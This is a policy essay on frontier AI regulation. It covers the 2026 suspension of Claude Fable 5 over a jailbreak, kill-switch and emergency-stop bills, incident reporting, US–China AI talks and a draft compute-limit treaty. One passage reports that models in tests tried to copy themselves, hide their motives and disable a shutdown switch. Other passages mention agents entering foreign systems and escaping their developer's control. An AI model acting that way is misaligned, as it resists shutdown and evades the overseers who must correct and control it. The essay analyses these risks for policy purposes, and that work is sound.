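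It is uncertain whether federal law will protect whistleblowers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the broader AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would have barred retaliation against them, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act has no such section. The Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. An employee could presumably do so too, but would have no protection under the Act if the employer worked out who had sent the report. SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive preemption, because it falls outside the areas the Act reserves for federal law. But the ban protects employees who report violations of safety duties, so it would be less useful if California could no longer enforce those duties.

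## Who can stop a dangerous system, and who responds in an emergency?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer because the US government had ordered it to keep them from foreigners. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. US officials had no legal power designed to stop a dangerous model, so they used export controls, which were written for another purpose.

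### Eighteen days without Fable

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to the general public on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

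Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what followed in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and the models were offline by 10 p.m.

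The order required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026)). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and the jailbreak had revealed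 only a few minor vulnerabilities.

A later account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, the jailbreak posed little additional danger.

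That may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list approved for access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China.

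On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

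### Stopping a model with a borrowed law

The order showed that the US government can get a commercial model switched off within hours. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can write privately to a company to say that it needs a licence for certain dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

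Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how customers use these models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asking whether his department had followed the required consultation process, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restrictions. The controls ended without a reported court ruling, so it remains unclear whether they would survive a legal challenge.

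Export law is also a poor tool for stopping a dangerous system, because it restricts who may use a model, not what the model may do. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5. The law would do little about a dangerous model that only American staff use inside a company.

The most serious gap was the lack of a standard. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but researchers don't know how to build them. If any jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier model could stay on sale. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

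- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Such a score would help officials compare cases. But the companies subject to the standard are writing it, so a government should test the standard and decide for itself what score justifies a suspension.

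Without a published standard, outsiders also can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denies that the order was related to those disputes. Later in June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview under a government access process, which suggests Anthropic was not the only target. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies dislike this case-by-case approach. Anthropic does support letting the government block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

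### Five designs for a stop power

One such power is already law in the European Union, and four American proposals would create others:

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What must be shown | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Breach of duties or systemic risk | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
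| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Takes effect when served | Department hearing, then federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Severe risk | A court | Evidence that satisfies a judge | Depends on the court | Higher court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system can cause such harm | Emergency order after consultation | Federal courts |
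| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Compute for the pause, capability for the ban | Congress, with a new cabinet secretary adjusting the compute threshold | The system meets the definition | Applies in advance | Federal courts |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, have independent experts evaluate its model, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. These powers are the strongest now in force, but they concern models on the European market, so withdrawing a model would not stop its developer from using it in its own laboratory in California.

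The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as release. It has two stages, which the text in the U.S. House of Representatives sets out in detail. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer must comply on the order's timetable. Before serving it, the Secretary has to offer the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
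2. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must replace it with a final order based on written findings.
4. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

An order can cover a whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access. It also applies to modified versions and, normally, to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

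This lower standard for a short order makes sense. Suppose a suspension costs users and the developer $50 million a day and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A 45-day order is then worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.2%, while a year-long suspension needs a chance above about 1.8%. But an official who acts on a 0.2% chance will be wrong about 499 times out of 500, so the law must make mistaken orders easy to reverse.

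A judge would be more independent than a cabinet secretary. American courts can issue temporary orders quickly, so the court order in Anthropic's draft bill need not take months. But a judge would have to understand technical evidence that might be classified and only hours old. The FRONTIER Act could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act first and requiring a court to review the order within, say, a week.

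Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, says the power applies when a deployed model causes such harm. The difference matters because an order that can be issued only after harm occurs cannot prevent that harm. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

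The Kill Switch Act's most useful provision would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Without this ability, a company might receive a lawful order and find that it doesn't know where all its agents are running. The requirement could also include regular shutdown drills.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies much less on emergency action because it combines its pause and permanent ban with licensing. Under a pause or a licensing system, officials don't have to recognise a danger within hours, because the developer is already barred from proceeding. This is the safest design if a dangerous system could escape before anyone noticed it. But society also loses the most under this design if the feared systems turn out to be harmless, because it forgoes their benefits even though no particular model has shown signs of danger.

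### When an order comes too late

A stop power works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 1,000 people would still have copies they could share. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and the June order had no effect on it.

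The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but probably not a stranger who downloaded the weights months earlier. A government could still order cloud companies and download sites to remove copies, which would make the model harder to get. Delaying publication of the weights is a better safeguard. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, while it can still withdraw access, and publish the weights only if no serious danger appears.

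Officials also can't stop a model they don't know about. They could not have used a federal emergency power against the Hugging Face attack until someone noticed it, and the attack might not have met the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A lower threshold for short, narrow restrictions would cover such a case, for example by letting officials disconnect one company's testing agents from the internet for a week.

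A highly capable agent might resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that developers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. These attempts are a reason to keep the switch in a system that agents cannot access, although they happened in tests and don't show that a model could succeed against a well-defended company.

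A shutdown can also cause harm if hospitals or banks depend on the model. The June suspension was less disruptive because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every place where their software called the suspended models and to reroute or disable those connections. A business that finds these connections before an emergency can switch to another model much faster.

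A government that can stop models also has power over the companies that make them. It could suspend a critic's model and approve a friend's, or threaten suspension to win unrelated concessions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must tell Congress about every order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. These are good safeguards, but the Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing or appoints the person who conducts it. Courts cannot review a provisional order for up to 45 days, except on constitutional grounds, and a young company could lose most of its customers in that time.

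The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent improvised bans. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction might not have blocked the June order, because Lutnick's stated reason was foreign military intelligence, and his department could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could close this gap by applying the same notice, evidence and hearing requirements to any national security order that takes a frontier model off the market.

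A government that depends on AI companies for growth may instead refuse to act when it should. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary need not issue an order even after a verifier's warning. Requiring the Secretary to explain each refusal to Congress in writing would make a warning harder to ignore.

### Reporting incidents in time

Officials usually learn about a dangerous system from its developer. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to report serious incidents:

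| Rule | What a developer reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent danger | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
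| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The European deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. After the first report, the developer sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

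SB 53 has a large gap in its incident reporting rules. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into ten companies but nobody was hurt, this would not count as a reportable loss of control. The developer would have to report it only if it met another part of the definition, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours and removes the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. Removing that requirement would give officials reports of near misses, which are the most useful reports for preventing a first catastrophe.

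There is little evidence from the first year of reporting. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that companies are telling officials about at least some incidents that killed nobody. But the number doesn't show whether the reports were prompt or what officials did with them. California's first annual summary, with anonymised figures, is due by 1 January 2027. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders have little basis for judging the European system.

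California's lawsuit could also give other companies a reason to define incidents narrowly, because their reports might be used as evidence against them. To encourage reporting, US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. AI regulators could likewise reduce penalties for developers that report incidents promptly and raise them for those that conceal incidents, while still holding developers responsible for serious harm.

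### Planning without a forecast

A report is useful only if the people who receive it know what to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. A government has to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have over the cloud company. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering these questions for many possible crises without first deciding which is most likely.

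Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. British planners prepared for pandemic influenza this way, then found their plans unsuited to Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. An unprecedented AI disaster could easily fall outside those limits.

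In the alternative method, planners first choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Each class has three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, which gives eight combinations per class. Planners then list the capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Finally, they rate each capability in each scenario by asking whether it is relevant, whether officials could improvise it, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what damage it might do.

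The pilot rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on the full list. They include mobilising institutions, acting jointly with other countries, verifying what has happened, and containing computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. Containing a deployment was needed less often but more likely to decide the outcome. In the pilot, only existential scenarios required the full set of containment powers.

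Officials generally could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities during a crisis. The gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist, while few officials have had to contain an AI system.

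Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Partial preparation could therefore leave a government with little protection against the worst cases.

These results are provisional. Each judgement rests on at most two ratings, all made by the research team itself, and the method assumes a reasonably competent government. It also doesn't address when to invest in an expensive capability. But Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap first steps that don't depend on the exact scores. Governments should name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check whether it has working contacts at developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. The US–China incident channel announced in September could provide one such contact. A government could test the arrangements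 with an exercise that begins with a phone call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the source

Resilience measures reduce the damage even if officials never identify the AI model responsible. They also help where powers to stop a system work least well, such as with open-weight models, foreign models and systems that nobody outside a company knows about.

Danny Jenkins, who heads the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, makes this argument about the June order. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to attack a test machine with ransomware. He wants the government to focus on strengthening computer systems, including by requiring each user and program to prove that it should have access. His company sells security products, but the advice is sound because the same defences work against human hackers. Hospitals and utilities also need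 backups that an intruder cannot reach, and staff who can keep essential services running by hand.

For biological threats, governments can monitor wastewater for new pathogens, screen orders for synthetic DNA, improve ventilation, and keep protective equipment and vaccine factories ready. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are one-eighth as many. This is true whether the outbreak began with an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist attack planned with AI advice.

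These are the kind of "no regret" policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they don't replace the power to stop a system. Better masks and backups would do little against a group that used AI to take over the state, or against AI systems that had gained control of the defences. These measures also take time to put in place. A hospital cannot replace its old computers during a cyberattack, and a vaccine factory that has not been built will not help in the first months of an epidemic.

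## What have governments agreed on across borders, and what more is proposed?

A country could adopt every duty, inspection and emergency power described so far and still suffer a catastrophe that began abroad. Travellers could bring in a pathogen within a day of its release. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026, Australia had no authority over the company's tests, and no AI agreement required the United States to warn Australia.

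Developers can also respond to strict rules by training their models somewhere else. They can't move quickly, because large data centres take years to build, and moving wouldn't exempt them from laws such as California's, which apply to any model that people in the state can use. President Trump suggested in November that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He also complained that chip exports had let other countries catch up, so safety was probably not his motive, but such a ban would keep more training by American companies subject to American law.

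Fear of falling behind is harder to deal with, because governments are in the same position as competing developers. Each might accept strict rules if its rivals did the same, but none wants to go first.

### Many declarations and one treaty

Governments have signed a good deal since 2023, nearly all of it voluntary:

| Agreement or body | Who takes part | Legal force | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
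| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | Named directly |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | None | Named, with a promise to work on thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | None | Safety in general terms |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None | Minor |
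| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024, without China | None | Members test for severe risks |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that choose to join, in Europe and beyond | Binding on states that ratify it, once five have | Not its purpose |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | The panel assesses it |

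The early declarations were the most direct about catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park in England, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul they named weapons of mass destruction and models that evade human oversight as risks, and they planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. It deals mainly with access, sustainability and inclusion, and the New Delhi declaration has similar priorities.

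The network of safety institutes does more practical work. Its members have tested models together and compared methods, which helps small countries that could not build a testing team alone. Joining the network gives an institute no new powers over developers. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments or companies use AI, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. But it does not cover national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes most research on systems not yet in use. States can also choose how to apply it to private companies. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

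The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts. Their brief on loss of control gives governments without their own specialists a common account of the evidence. The dialogue is a yearly meeting, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI, so both leave out much of the danger of conflict between states. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

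So none of the agreements that address catastrophe are binding, and the one agreement that binds states has another purpose. The two leading AI powers are also gathering partners separately. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI at all.

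### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks that followed as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side, and Stan reports that it proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

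Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced two commitments, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own list of results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They differ in three places:

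| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that the Chinese list does not mention. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. The wording could matter if the two sides disagree about a report, because specialists normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to stay silent could argue that a misbehaving office agent was not an "SI incident".

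Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

The leaders also had different ambitions. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*). A day or two later, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift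 toward global governance" (Stan).

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date for the alert channel or details of how officials would handle an alert.

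Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and announced no major breakthrough. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, TVN24 reports, but he did not name any in the remarks it quotes.

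Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in military decisions and agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a vaguer report from Xinhua that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover far more, but "major" is undefined, and Bessent's description is the only public account of the agreement so far.

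Other disputes between the United States and China could also disrupt the talks. The United States tightened its chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After a senior American politician visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled some military talks and suspended talks on climate. It could also cancel or suspend the AI talks, perhaps just when a warning was most needed.

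### Warnings, shared tests and red lines

Several proposals would go further without setting a binding limit on how powerful AI may become. They ask different people to act, and some make a broken promise much easier to recognise than others:

| Proposal | Who must act | What they promise | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Governments, using reports from developers | To warn each other quickly | An incident that one side knew about and kept quiet |
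| Shared testing standards | Government institutes and developers | To run comparable tests before release | A release without results, or results that nobody can reproduce |
| Red lines | Governments, through national law | To prevent specified uses and behaviour | Proof that a state allowed one |
| Paced development | Developers, ideally with their governments | To keep to an agreed pace or pause together | A training run or release outside the agreed terms |

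A channel for reporting AI incidents would require the least of governments, and it has a precedent in nuclear safety. In April 1986 the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Five months later states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of any accident that may send significant radiation across a border. An AI channel needs an equally clear trigger. Governments could agree to notify each other within 24 hours of learning that a frontier model's weights have been stolen, that agents have entered foreign systems without permission, or that copies are running outside their developer's control.

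A government can warn others only about incidents it knows of, so a hotline between governments depends on domestic reporting rules. In the Hugging Face case, even a perfect hotline would have carried no warning for the first week because OpenAI's monitoring was slow.

Its greatest value may be preventing retaliation. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals, it would look like an American attack to Chinese investigators. The Americans could call promptly to explain that nobody had ordered it, but a state that had ordered an attack could tell the same story. The caller should therefore provide something the other side can use, such as the addresses of the machines involved and a way to block the agents.

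A phone line between governments also helps only if officials answer it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills between named officials would be an easy way to form one.

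Shared testing standards pose a different problem, because a good test for biological weapons risk contains dangerous knowledge. Neither the United States nor China would give the other its questions. They could still agree on how long testers work, whether testers get a version of the model without safeguards, and how to check that the model has not recognised the test. Each country could then use its own secret questions. Results would be hard to compare across borders, but it would be easy to spot a developer that had skipped the tests. A common standard also would not settle what happens after a model fails.

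Red lines would ban a few AI uses and behaviors outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and staff of leading developers. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without human approval. With only weeks left before the deadline, no such agreement is in sight.

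Red lines are appealing because states can accept them while disagreeing about nearly everything else, and because they need not slow ordinary research or commerce much. But some are far easier to check than others. An examiner can test in a laboratory whether a model tries to copy itself, but nobody outside a country's armed forces can readily check whether software has influenced a nuclear launch procedure.

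A ban on behaviour also needs careful wording, because an agent may break it against its developer's wishes. A rule such as "No system shall copy itself" leaves a government's own duty largely unclear. Other states could hold a government to a promise to make developers test for self-copying, contain any model that can do it and report escapes.

### Slowing down together

The most ambitious proposals concern the speed of development. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* raised the idea of jointly paced development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took it up in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised, he proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and that countries cooperate, which no company can bring about alone.

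A week earlier, three state legislators who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had made a related proposal. They asked leading developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework and have third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They stressed that the framework would not replace government action, which they expected to be slower than the technology. The companies would have to set the terms, so there are no specific commitments to breach yet.

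Those terms are difficult to write because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. Suppose developers have been quadrupling the compute in their largest training runs every year and agree to double it instead. They would then take four years to reach the compute they would otherwise have reached in two. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the performance expected after two years would arrive after 2.8. The pact would therefore delay that performance by less than ten months, though slower growth in compute might also slow the work on algorithms.

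Developers could instead agree on warning signs that would trigger a pause, such as an agent disabling its monitoring. If one developer found such a sign, all of them would stop similar training until an outside evaluator confirmed that each had a defence against the problem. Continuing to train would then be a clear breach. But a company could halt its competitors by reporting a problem, so the evaluator would also have to confirm the warning.

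### Cheats, leads and cartels

The usual objection to any of these agreements is that a rival may sign and cheat. The risk is small for warnings and shared tests, since a country that keeps its promise loses little if the other does not. It is greater for an agreement to slow development. Trump claims that the United States leads China by at least a year. If American developers paused while a Chinese one secretly continued, and discovery took three months, the United States would lose about a quarter of that lead before it could resume. But a president has strong reasons to exaggerate, and if the true lead is three months, the same deception would erase it. The case for a joint slowdown therefore depends on how quickly each side could detect the other's cheating, which is the main problem for a verified treaty.

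Trump himself objects that China wants a slowdown because it is behind. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading", he said in September, according to CBS News. The suspicion is reasonable, since extra time would help China build its own chip industry. But a joint slowdown would not automatically close the gap. If each new generation of models took both countries twice as long, a one-generation lead would last twice as many months. China would gain mainly by copying, either by stealing model weights or by training on the outputs of American models, because a limit on new research would not slow that. An American negotiator could answer this by insisting that the deal include better security for weights and limits on copying.

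US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise between companies to delay products closely resembles one. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The law is also useful here, because today's leading companies could use a safety pact to keep prices high and newcomers out.

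Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Companies can generally share security information and develop technical standards if they don't use these to fix prices or exclude rivals. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit. The three legislators' letter gives no protection either, because a state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the conduct.

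Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements, with public terms and an agency to supervise them. It could also set the pace of AI development by statute, so competitors would not need an agreement. Antitrust law does not stop companies from lobbying together for such a statute. Chinese developers would not face the same terms unless Beijing imposed them.

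## How would a binding international limit on AI development work?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to halt its own developers just because the other promises to do the same, so a binding treaty would need inspections.

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a 15-article treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

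### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would lead the treaty and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore aims for global membership. Members could buy AI chips, but non-members normally could not and might also face sanctions. A technical body would organise inspections and update the rules. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory, so Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

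The limits depend on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body exempts a safe use such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
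| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and Meta used about 38 times the limit to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Developers could keep selling their existing models but could not train successors on a similar scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

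Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing capacity than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt nearly all hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

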